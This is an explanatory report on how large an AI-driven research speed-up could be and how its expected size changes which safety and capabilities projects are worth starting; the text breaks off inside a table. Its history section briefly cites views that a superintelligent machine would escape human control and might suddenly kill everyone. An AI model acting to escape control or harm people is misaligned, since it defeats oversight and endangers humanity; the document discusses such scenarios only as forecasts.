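# How the expected size of an AI research speed-up changes which safety and capabilities projects are worth pursuing

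## What is an AI research speed-up, and why would its size affect decisions?

An AI research speed-up is the factor by which AI systems increase the pace of research. At a speed-up of 10, a field does in one year what would take ten years without AI. Companies that develop AI already use AI systems to write code, analyse papers and generate training data (Eth and Davidson, 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*). They may eventually hand over the rest of the work too. Nobody knows how large a speed-up would follow, and forecasts range from a modest gain to a factor of a thousand or more.

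The size of the speed-up matters because research takes years. By the time a long project started today is finished, AI systems may be doing similar work much faster. Choosing such a project, or funding one with a five-year grant, therefore involves a guess about the speed-up, even if the guess is that there will be none.

### Years of research in calendar time

In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to their scenario of AI development, AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define the speed-up by comparing two versions of the leading AI company with much the same computing power. Staff at the first use AI systems to help find better algorithms, while staff at the second may not use systems newer than 2024 for that purpose. If the second company needs five weeks to make the progress the first makes in one, the speed-up is 5. Dividing the time a research project would take the second company by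 the speed-up gives the time it would take the first.

| Research speed-up | A present-day year of research takes | A present-day decade takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 8 months | 6 years 8 months |
| 3x | 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
| 10x | about 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 100x | under 4 days | about 5 weeks |
| 1,000x | under 9 hours | under 4 days |

Human institutions do not speed up along with the research. A board that meets monthly would have ten months of progress to review at each meeting if the speed-up were 10x, and about 83 years of progress if it were 1,000x. In a September 2023 talk at the AI company Anthropic, Davidson described what ten years of AI progress in one year would mean. Training algorithms had been improving by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which compounds to about 10,000 over ten years. He compared the result to going from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to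 something close to GPT-4 within twelve months and without extra computing power.

The largest speed-up factors are somewhat suspect as measurements. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that AI systems may eventually make discoveries that unaided humans would never have made, and for those discoveries the speed-up factor is infinite. A speed-up of 1,000x or more is therefore best read as a loose average over fields, including some where the comparison with human researchers no longer makes sense.

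### Which research speeds up

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. It covers new model designs and training methods, better data, and "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps. Safety research aims to reduce the harm that AI systems cause, including by making them reliably do what their makers intend. Some research fits both categories. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes models more likely to do as asked, which is a safety aim, but Eth and Davidson also count it among the biggest software advances in the use of language models. The distinction still matters because AI may not speed up both kinds of research equally.

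Automated AI research is when AI systems do most or all of the work of AI researchers, from choosing questions to running experiments. Eth and Davidson define full automation as a system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Such a system would be AI that improves AI, which is why forecasters expect the largest effects in AI research.

AI improves partly through more computing power and partly through better algorithms, and forecasters use effective compute to measure both together. METR (2025), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, defines the gain in effective compute between two models as the factor by which the older model's computing power would have had to increase, with its algorithms unchanged, to match the newer model. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance,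 effective compute has risen fourfold. METR used this measure to make "3x" testable, defining it as effective compute growing by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

METR's 3x means something different from a 3x from Kokotajlo and Lifland. METR compares the future with the past, and its measure includes growth in spending on chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare a company that uses AI with the same company without it, and they hold computing power nearly fixed. Suppose that good ideas become harder to find, and human researchers alone would progress at half their old pace. AI that doubled this pace would be a real 2x speed-up, but it would only bring progress back to the old pace, so the speed-up would not show in the historical trend.

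Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Here, a takeoff is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years, but writers use these terms very differently. According to AI Impacts, a research group, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves "fast" for minutes to days and "slow" for decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an economic upheaval. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a definition that measures the time from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

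### Labour, progress, date and duration

People who argue about "how much AI will speed things up" often mean different quantities. One is the labour multiplier, the factor by which AI increases the available research labour. It could be very large. In a toy calculation, Davidson supposed that the chips used to train a human-level AI system could afterwards run it 40 million times a second, where one run might equal a second of a person's thought. Even if each second of human-quality work took a thousand runs, the company would gain the equivalent of 40,000 researchers. Leading laboratories employed hundreds at the time.

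Progress would not rise in proportion to the number of AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats research effort as a combination of human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments, and adding AI researchers does not add computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine AI that writes code about 100 times faster than a company's human programmers. They estimate that overall progress would rise only about fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. They reach this figure by judging several separate gains, but simple arithmetic shows how such a gap can arise. If coding took 80 per cent of research time and became 100 times faster, research would take 0.2 + 0.008 of the old time, a speed-up of 4.8, and even infinitely fast coding would raise that only to 5.

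A speed-up in algorithms alone must be discounted further to give the speed-up in AI progress as a whole. Davidson guessed that software improvements had driven about half of recent progress. If that half went ten times faster and computing power kept growing as before, total progress would run at 5.5 times its old pace. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore describe the same speed-up as tenfold or as five- or sixfold, depending on whether they mean algorithms or AI progress overall.

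When a speed-up will begin is a separate question from how large it will be. Someone could expect automated AI research within two years and think it will only double the pace of progress, or expect it in 2050 and think it will change everything within months. Evidence that AI systems are improving quickly mostly helps predict the date, and is much less useful for predicting how much experiments, or people who insist on approving decisions, would slow progress afterwards.

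How much research a speed-up yields depends on how long it lasts. A tenfold speed-up that lasts three months yields two and a half years' worth of research, while a threefold one that lasts five years yields fifteen. Whether a speed-up lasts depends on how fast the remaining problems get harder. In Davidson's example, a single AI worker writes three papers in three months, and the findings double the software's efficiency, so two such workers can now run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two workers finish in two months, and progress speeds up. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows down. Davidson notes that a temporary period of tenfold progress is possible even in the second case.

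### When a forecast matters

A forecast is relevant to a decision only if a different value would change the choice. This rule comes from decision theory. Stanford's *Value-of-Information* states that information is worth nothing to someone who will not change the decision. The rule is easy to forget because a question can be fascinating and hotly disputed even when its answer would not affect the decision.

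Suppose an AI safety researcher is choosing between two options. She can start a five-year theoretical programme, say on whether one can prove that an AI system will keep to the goals it learned in training. Or she can prepare to supervise AI systems that do research, by learning to set them well-posed problems and building checks that catch false results. Suppose also that the speed-up, whatever its size, begins in two years and applies to her field.

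A researcher might be choosing between starting a five-year theory programme and preparing to supervise AI researchers. If the speed-up is 1.2x, she should probably start the theory, because AI will not finish it much sooner than she would and there is little supervising to do yet. If it is 10x, AI researchers could finish the programme in six months, provided that someone can pose the problem properly and tell a valid proof from a merely plausible one. Supervision would then be scarcer than theory work, so she should prepare to supervise. The difference between 10x and 1,000x is far larger, since the programme would shrink from six months to under two days, but it would not change her decision, so she has no reason to spend a month finding out which it is. A government would have good reason to find out if it were working out how quickly it must be able to halt a dangerous project.

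Some invented numbers make the test exact. Let the theory be worth 10 if the speed-up is small and 2 if it is large, and let preparing to supervise be worth 4 if it is small and 12 if it is large. If she thinks the two cases equally likely, the theory has an expected value of 6 and supervision one of 8, so she prepares to supervise. With a perfect forecast in hand before choosing, she would get 10 in the one case and 12 in the other, an average of 11. The forecast is worth the difference, 3. In general, with *a* for the action, *s* for the size of the speed-up and *U* for the value of the outcome:

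Value of forecast = E[maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

If supervision came out ahead in both cases, the two terms would be equal and the forecast would have no value to her, however uncertain she was. An imperfect forecast helps only if it can move her estimate past the point of indifference, which in this example is a 37.5 per cent chance of a large speed-up. A forecast that raised her estimate from 50 to 80 per cent would not change her choice.

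When the speed-up starts and how long it lasts also matter. If the tenfold speed-up begins in six years rather than two, she can finish the theory before it arrives, so its size no longer affects this choice. A very brief speed-up might end before she has used her preparation.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) admitted that a formal model confirming a very rapid takeoff would be of little use to him, since he already expected one and would not change his policies, whereas a model showing he was wrong would have been very valuable. He did think it was worth finding out how steeply AI would improve near the human level, because that determines whether the world has time to react.

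### From the intelligence explosion to the takeoff debates

The idea that machines might speed up research on machines predates most of the technology. The British statistician I. J. Good imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. At that stage, Good (1962) wrote, there would be "an explosive development in science". His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its classic form. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed humans at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The science-fiction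 writer Vernor Vinge quoted this condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) but did not believe it would hold. He argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Good's argument doesn't specify a rate of improvement. Each machine could design a better one even if the improvement were only one per cent every ten years. Yudkowsky addressed this gap with a number from nuclear physics, the average count of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. The reaction dies out if this number is below one and grows if it is above one. Similarly, if reinvested intelligence yields less than was put in, the result is a "fizzle", in which each advance leads to a smaller one and progress peters out. Returns slightly above one give a "combustion", a gradual acceleration spread over the whole economy, a view he attributed roughly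 to the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's version, the world economy would still double every month to every year. Yudkowsky expected returns well above one, which would produce an explosion.

During the 2010s the dispute turned to what the world would look like just before the most powerful systems arrived. Those who expected a slow takeoff argued that somebody always builds a worse version first, and that a somewhat worse AI researcher would already have transformed the economy. Their opponents thought that weaker systems might have little effect until they reached some threshold. The two sides also struggled to agree on what they disagreed about. In a 2021 reply, Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's description of the fast view, in which economic growth would leap to 3,000 per cent a year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent until AI suddenly killed everyone.

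As of late 2026, AI research is partly automated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found mixed evidence on the effects of this automation and reported that experts disagree about whether it could dramatically accelerate progress within a decade. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), published in September, calls the evidence preliminary but says it suggests that automation could radically speed up AI progress, despite diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

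## How large could the speed-up be?

A thousandfold increase in research labour would almost certainly not bring a thousandfold increase in progress, because some parts of research would carry on at their old pace. The arithmetic that capped the gain from infinitely fast coding at 5x is an instance of Amdahl's law, which goes back to an argument that the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. If AI accelerates a share *p* of research time by a factor *s*, then

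Research speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 2,000 hours and AI does 90 per cent of the work a thousand times faster. Those 1,800 hours shrink to less than two, but the other 200 remain, so the whole project goes only about 9.9 times faster. For a speed-up of 500x, AI would have to accelerate 99.9 per cent of the work by the same factor, leaving only two hours at the original speed.

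| Share of research time accelerated | AI 10 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.9x | 10x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 91x | 100x |
| 99.9% | 9.9x | 500x | 1,000x |

The law assumes a fixed division of work, so it underestimates the speed-up for a laboratory that can reorganise itself. If researchers had almost unlimited thinking available, they could plan each experiment more thoroughly, run it at a smaller scale and stop it as soon as it looked hopeless. How much this would help depends on how well extra labour can replace computing power.

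### Labour and computing power

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let L be research labour and C the computing power available for experiments, both set to 1 today, and suppose that they matter equally at the start. A standard formula for the combined research effort R is

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 0.5 the formula is Amdahl's law with *p* = ½, and a thousandfold increase in labour only doubles research effort. At σ = 0.8 the same increase raises it about eightfold, and no amount of labour could raise it more than sixteenfold. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of L × C, so the same increase raises research effort about 32-fold, and there is no ceiling.

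A fairly small change in one parameter changes the estimated speed-up from 2x to 32x, and nobody knows the parameter's value. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, cites an attempt by Whitfill and Wu to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but the results were inconclusive. Experiments do use a lot of computing power. The paper cites one estimate that they took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs took the rest.

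*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, works through a case with σ = 1. In it, AI replaces every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, so the labour multiplier is 900. Faster thinking multiplies the pace of software progress by the square root of 30, about 5.5. The extra copies help less because they duplicate one another's work, and under the paper's median assumptions they multiply the pace by about 2.8. Together, the two effects make software progress about 15x faster.

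### Diminishing returns

The 15x is the speed-up on the day the AI researchers start work. Forecasters summarise how quickly the easy improvements run out after that in a number called *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. A doubling of software here means that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or fewer but better ones who get as much done. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last. If it is below 1, each takes longer. In Davidson and Houlden's model,

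Next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(k(1/r − 1))

where *k* reflects how much extra labour helps, and is about 0.3 on their median assumptions. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before. At that rate it would take 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement, to halve the doubling time. With *r* at 0.8, each doubling takes about 5 per cent longer. People often treat *r* = 1 as the line between an explosion and a fizzle, but close to that line the initial speed-up matters more than which side of it the world is on.

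### The case for a large speed-up

Eth and Davidson argue that AI progress could accelerate dramatically without any new chips. Once AI can do all the work of AI research, each software improvement would give an AI company a larger or more capable AI workforce on the same chips, which would then improve the software again. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can start using better software almost immediately.

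This loop speeds up only if *r* is above 1, and Eth and Davidson argue that it probably is. They estimate that the efficiency of language models has been doubling about every six months, and that software has been improving faster than the number of researchers has been growing. But researchers' computing power was also growing rapidly, which may explain some of the improvement. AI software also may not keep improving this easily. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of algorithms of all kinds in which nearly half of the algorithm families had essentially no efficiency gains on large problems over several decades.

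Davidson and Houlden try to correct for such problems, starting from an estimate of *r* = 1.4 for computer vision. They raise it to about 4, because efficient training also produces more capable models and because techniques applied after training bring further gains. Then they cut it to 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, because computing power would no longer be growing and returns should worsen as software approaches its limits. All of these corrections involve guesswork, and a somewhat larger final cut would have put *r* below 1.

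In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

To find out how much progress all this adds up to, Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The initial speed-up in software progress ranged from 2x to 32x, with a median of 8x. Most of the methods they tried had pointed higher, to between 10x and 28x, but they chose to be conservative, partly because weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements. They held computing power constant and assumed that nobody would pause to check the work or make it safe. These are the chances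 they arrived at, given that AI has fully automated AI research:

| Progress at recent rates | Fits into a year or less | Fits into four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Years of progress include the gains that normally come from more computing power. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so fitting three years of progress into one takes six years' worth of software improvement. They compare three years of progress to the step from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. They think a speed-up averaging more than 3x over a year could easily happen and more than 10x is possible, but 30x would need a major change of paradigm. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

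Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, get to a similar size by asking what would happen if researchers became slower. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power:

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
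| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, as at leading companies now | Level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The 50 years stand for AI that thinks 50 times as fast as people during one calendar year. Most readers will feel that the slow company, with a week to work and a fifth of the staff, would get very little done despite its many chips. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the normal company would match its progress in a tenth of a year or less. The step from the normal company to the automated one is at least as big as the step from the slow company to the normal one. Anyone who shares the intuition about the slow company should therefore expect automation to speed up progress at least 10x, and Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess is about 20x. Even on this optimistic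 argument, a 2,500-fold increase in the quantity of labour, plus a rise in its quality, produces only a 20-fold increase in progress.

One reason to doubt the symmetry is that AI companies may already have roughly the right balance of researchers and chips. Losing researchers would then hurt more than gaining them would help, just as a farmer would grow far less wheat with a hundredth of the water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland answer that computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and both inputs still matter, so the balance can't be that delicate.

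A commenter on the post replied that the scarce resource is experiments close to the size of the largest models, and that the number of these has not grown. Even unlimited experiments on models as weak as GPT-2 might not have led to today's reasoning models, because GPT-2 was not capable enough to show that the techniques worked. Someone in the same discussion answered that AI researchers could aim for smaller models and run many experiments near that size. This might set back algorithmic progress by a bit over four years, which a company moving at 20x speed would make up in under three months.

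The thought experiment is useful for identifying people whose intuitions conflict. It can't show which intuition to give up, because nobody has run the slow company either.

### What could keep the speed-up small

The commenter's objection is part of a wider worry about experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not sustain an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments do have to grow this way. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones, and AI might find better ways to do this, but small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale.

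Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) adds to the worry by suggesting that much of the measured improvement in software may come from a handful of innovations that pay off more as training runs get bigger. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computing power. If A is already as large as T, improving A a thousandfold has no effect until T increases. But the Epoch AI article also reports that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software was improving, which is a reason to expect a larger speed-up.

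AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the software. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing power, total efficiency can at most double, however much AI improves one of them. Some parts are also close to their limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can work on whatever is holding it back.

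Training also takes time. A large training run can take three months or more, so a company that had to train each new model from scratch would get at most four rounds of improvement a year, however good its AI researchers were. It could get round this by improving an existing model instead of starting again, by using some of its efficiency gains to shorten runs, or both. If training became ten times as efficient, a three-month run would take nine days for the same result. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which companies use part of their software progress to shorten training, and their broad conclusions held.

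*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats the problem more generally. It focuses on the "generation time", which is how long one round of AI improving AI takes. Suppose the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, and each doubling also doubles the speed of the AI researchers. The second doubling then takes one year, the third six months, and so on. In this idealised case, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

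Ord proves that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite number and the improvements add up to an infinite one. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, however short, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so capability stays finite however large the gain from each one.

The result also bears on finite speed-ups, which matters because nobody in the debate seems to expect infinite capability. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. If they can't, he finds it plausible that each round would bring a fixed percentage gain, so progress would accelerate for a while, settle at a new, much faster exponential rate, and then level off. Suppose a round takes a year now, can never take less than a month, and always brings the same percentage gain. The speed-up then cannot exceed 12x. To reach 1,000x,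 a round would have to take less than nine hours. Bigger gains in each round would raise this limit, so a minimum generation time does not by itself rule out a large speed-up. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said AI improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

Data could also be a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues report that from 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, companies have got around the shortage by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of the answers. Much of AI research allows such quick checks, but in fields like biology feedback is slower and more expensive.

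In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson responds to the objection that AI would need millions of worked examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Davidson concedes in the subtitle that data bottlenecks will slow the explosion, but argues that only today's learning algorithms need so many examples. AI that is superhuman at AI research could invent an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer, and could do so inside a data centre.

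This assumes that AI can become superhuman at research before the data problem has been solved. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disputes that in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He argues that research consists of skills people learn from experience, such as designing experiments and coordinating dozens of projects, so AI would need the scarce data just to get started. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Reed argues that even fully automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence in every domain. The dispute depends on whether AI can learn research skills from problems it sets itself. If it can, the data shortage might delay the loop by months, but otherwise the loop can't proceed until people supply the experience.

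Research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth the effort, is the skill that matters most here. Good taste can partly replace computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiments can run fewer of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland's fivefold estimate was for AI that codes superbly but has weaker taste. They estimate a 417-fold speed-up for AI that surpasses the best human researchers altogether.

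Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at research taste. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which people and models chose what to do next in AI research. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. However, choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a good research programme, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

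### What researchers have measured so far

Some figures describe how much work companies give to AI. Anthropic reports that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Its R&D Automation Index measures the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic found that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, using its own models to make the ratings.

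The share of work AI does is different from how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35x. The actual speed-up could be higher because AI also helps people with the remaining 74 per cent, but Anthropic has found no sustained 2x acceleration.

Workers' own estimates of their productivity gains are higher. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, and Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview reported about 4x. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x is very likely too high. Even if engineers did become four times as productive, research would speed up by less, because the experiments they wait for would not run four times faster.

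Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap in software development. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Under Amdahl's law, a gap of this size between activity and releases would arise if coding made up a little over a third of the work behind a release.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) looked at harder work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two case studies are thin evidence about how often AI fails, but they fit the suspicion that AI's research judgement is lagging behind its ability to carry out the work.

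Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort, which they set at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
- the growth in research effort for each extra point of AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks;
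- the growth in capability for a given improvement in algorithms, which they estimate at 6.5.

For the loop to sustain itself, the missing quantity would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point of capability must make research at least 15 per cent or so more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as the Anthropic staff reported, each point raised it by about 9 per cent. On this estimate the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

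The gap between the gain of 9 per cent per point and the 15 per cent threshold is less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, rather than threefold. That rate would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. But if the true productivity gain was 2x rather than 4x, each point brought only about 4 per cent, which is below both thresholds.

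In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) attribute the experts' disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence. Some of that evidence would be cheap to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A company could also randomly vary how many researchers and how much computing power each team gets, which would cost more but would directly measure how well labour substitutes for computing power.

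### Plausible sizes, and how long they could last

Current measurements are consistent with a speed-up of between very little and 2x. A speed-up of this size could last for many years, because it only requires AI to keep doing part of the work while the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grow as usual.

A larger speed-up requires much more automation. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to take over at least two-thirds of research time for 3x and more than 90 per cent for anything above 10x, unless laboratories found ways to avoid the slow parts. In a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a threefold acceleration by 2029 a 20 per cent chance. If full automation arrives, 3x to 10x seems the most defensible range, because it includes Davidson and Houlden's central estimates and allows for substantial bottlenecks. Greenblatt and Lifland's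 20x refers to algorithms alone, so it would mean roughly 10x for AI progress overall if computing power kept growing at its usual rate.

The larger the speed-up, the sooner it uses up whatever improvements are available. Davidson and Houlden estimate that after full automation, software could improve by another 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at recent rates before reaching its limits. They call this the most uncertain part of their model. Dividing the remaining progress by the speed-up gives a rough maximum for how long software alone could sustain it:

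| Speed-up in overall AI progress | If 6 years' worth remains | If 16 years' worth remains |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2 years | 5 years 4 months |
| 10x | 7 months | 19 months |
| 100x | 3 weeks | 2 months |
| 1,000x | 2 days | 6 days |

Progress would probably slow well before the limit. New chips could prolong a 3x speed-up, since companies would have years to install them, but they would come too late to prolong a 1,000x speed-up. A 1,000x speed-up could last a whole year only if there were a thousand years' worth of improvements left to find, which is more than 60 times Davidson and Houlden's upper estimate.

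## When does it pay to leave research for future AI systems?

If AI will soon make research several times faster, some projects that look worthwhile today may be worth postponing. Scientists faced a simpler version of this problem in the 1990s, when computers were improving so quickly that a long calculation could finish sooner if they waited to run it on a faster machine.

### Waiting for better equipment

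In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out how long to wait. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and that a researcher buys one computer and uses it for the whole calculation. If the job would take N months on today's computer, and the researcher waits *s* months before buying, then

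Months until the job finishes = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

In Gottbrath and colleagues' analysis, a researcher with a long computation finishes soonest by buying a computer once a new one could do the job in 26 months, which is how long computers take to become about 2.7 times faster. Any job that would take less than 26 months today should start at once. A job that would take 41.2 months today should wait a year, because it would then take 26 months and finish about three months sooner than if it had started immediately. The researcher would also have that year free.

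The same reasoning works for anything that improves at a steady rate. If the rate is *g* a year, the longest job worth starting takes 1/*g* years. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* applies this to training AI models. If better chips were the only source of progress, no run should last longer than about 3.55 years. Epoch AI later included better algorithms, which it estimates triple training efficiency each year, and the limit fell to 8.6 months. If the pace of research in some field doubled every year, then by this rule no project in it longer than about 17 months would be worth starting.

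Taken too far, this logic leads to never starting anything. Andrew Kennedy studied the problem for starships, where each crew has a reason to wait because a later, faster ship may overtake it. Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006) showed that for a given rate of growth there is a best time to leave, and that anyone who leaves later also arrives later. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes an example with a destination six light years away and growth of 1.4 per cent a year. The best time to leave is about 635 years from now, for a journey of 145 years.

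Kennedy also thought it irrational to wait longer in the hope of a breakthrough. In a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar travel, he argued that one discovery was unlikely to change the overall rate of growth by much. People who postpone research because of AI are betting on such a change, so the strength of their case depends on how good their forecast is. Even steady trends are unsafe to rely on. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the calculation about computers but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail.

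A sudden speed-up is easier to analyse than steady growth. Suppose research becomes S times faster in D years' time, and a project would take N years at today's pace. Someone who waits finishes after D + N/S years. Waiting therefore beats starting now, and carrying on at today's pace, only if

N > D × S / (S − 1)

If a 1.5x speed-up is two years away, waiting for it finishes a project sooner only if the project would take more than six years without it. That threshold falls to three years for a 3x speed-up, about 2.2 years for 10x and barely over two years for 1,000x. Once the speed-up exceeds 10x or so, its date matters much more to this decision than its size.

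All these calculations assume that whoever starts early has to keep using the old equipment. Researchers can usually avoid this by handing a half-finished project to AI. Starting now then always finishes the project sooner, but with a speed-up of S, two years of early work save only 2/S years. That is eight months at 3x, about ten weeks at 10x and less than 18 hours at 1,000x.

Researchers who start a project early give up whatever else they could have done with that time. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* gives an example. A team could spend seven months on one big project, or it could do ten small projects in six months and then use AI to finish the big one in another two. The second plan delays the big project by a month but also completes the ten small ones. It fails if the big project was urgent or if the AI turns out to be unable to do the work.

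### Which kinds of work gain from being early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when a given amount of work does most to reduce threats to humanity's survival. He argued that people foresee the near future better than the distant future. Someone who spends ten years on a particular danger may learn that another danger was worse, that the work would have happened anyway, or that later tools would have made it much easier. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth if done later.

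Other work gains from an early start. Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens, people who train early have longer to use their skills, and recruiting others can multiply the labour available later. Ord thought that such work could plausibly be ten times as valuable if done early. Research with many sequential stages also needs an early start, although he was least sure how much this mattered. He thought specific research was worth doing early if it shows which direction to take or wins a field enough credibility to attract others.

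When Ord wrote, expert surveys put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. A movement that grows by 20 per cent a year becomes about a hundred times larger or more over that period, but grows by less than half in two years. Anyone who expects automated AI research soon therefore has less reason to prioritize recruitment than Ord did. They also have less reason to worry about nearsightedness, since today's systems are a better guide to those of 2028 than 2014's were to those of 2040. But a larger expected speed-up strengthens Ord's point about later tools.

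### If only the total matters

Some people who work on AI safety believe that most of the important research will happen at "crunch time", when AI systems are doing much of the research and are close to being dangerous. In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, Gietelink Oldenziel traces this belief to an assumption he calls the additive model. Under this model, making AI safe takes a certain total amount of research, and it doesn't matter which parts humans do and which parts AI does.

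Invented numbers show what follows. Suppose people do five years' worth of safety research now, and AI systems later get a window of one calendar year in which their safety research can still make a difference. At a speed-up of S they do S years' worth, so present work makes up 5/(5 + S) of the total:

| Research speed-up | AI research in a one-year window | Present work as a share of the total |
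|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 years' worth | 62.5% |
| 10x | 10 years' worth | 33% |
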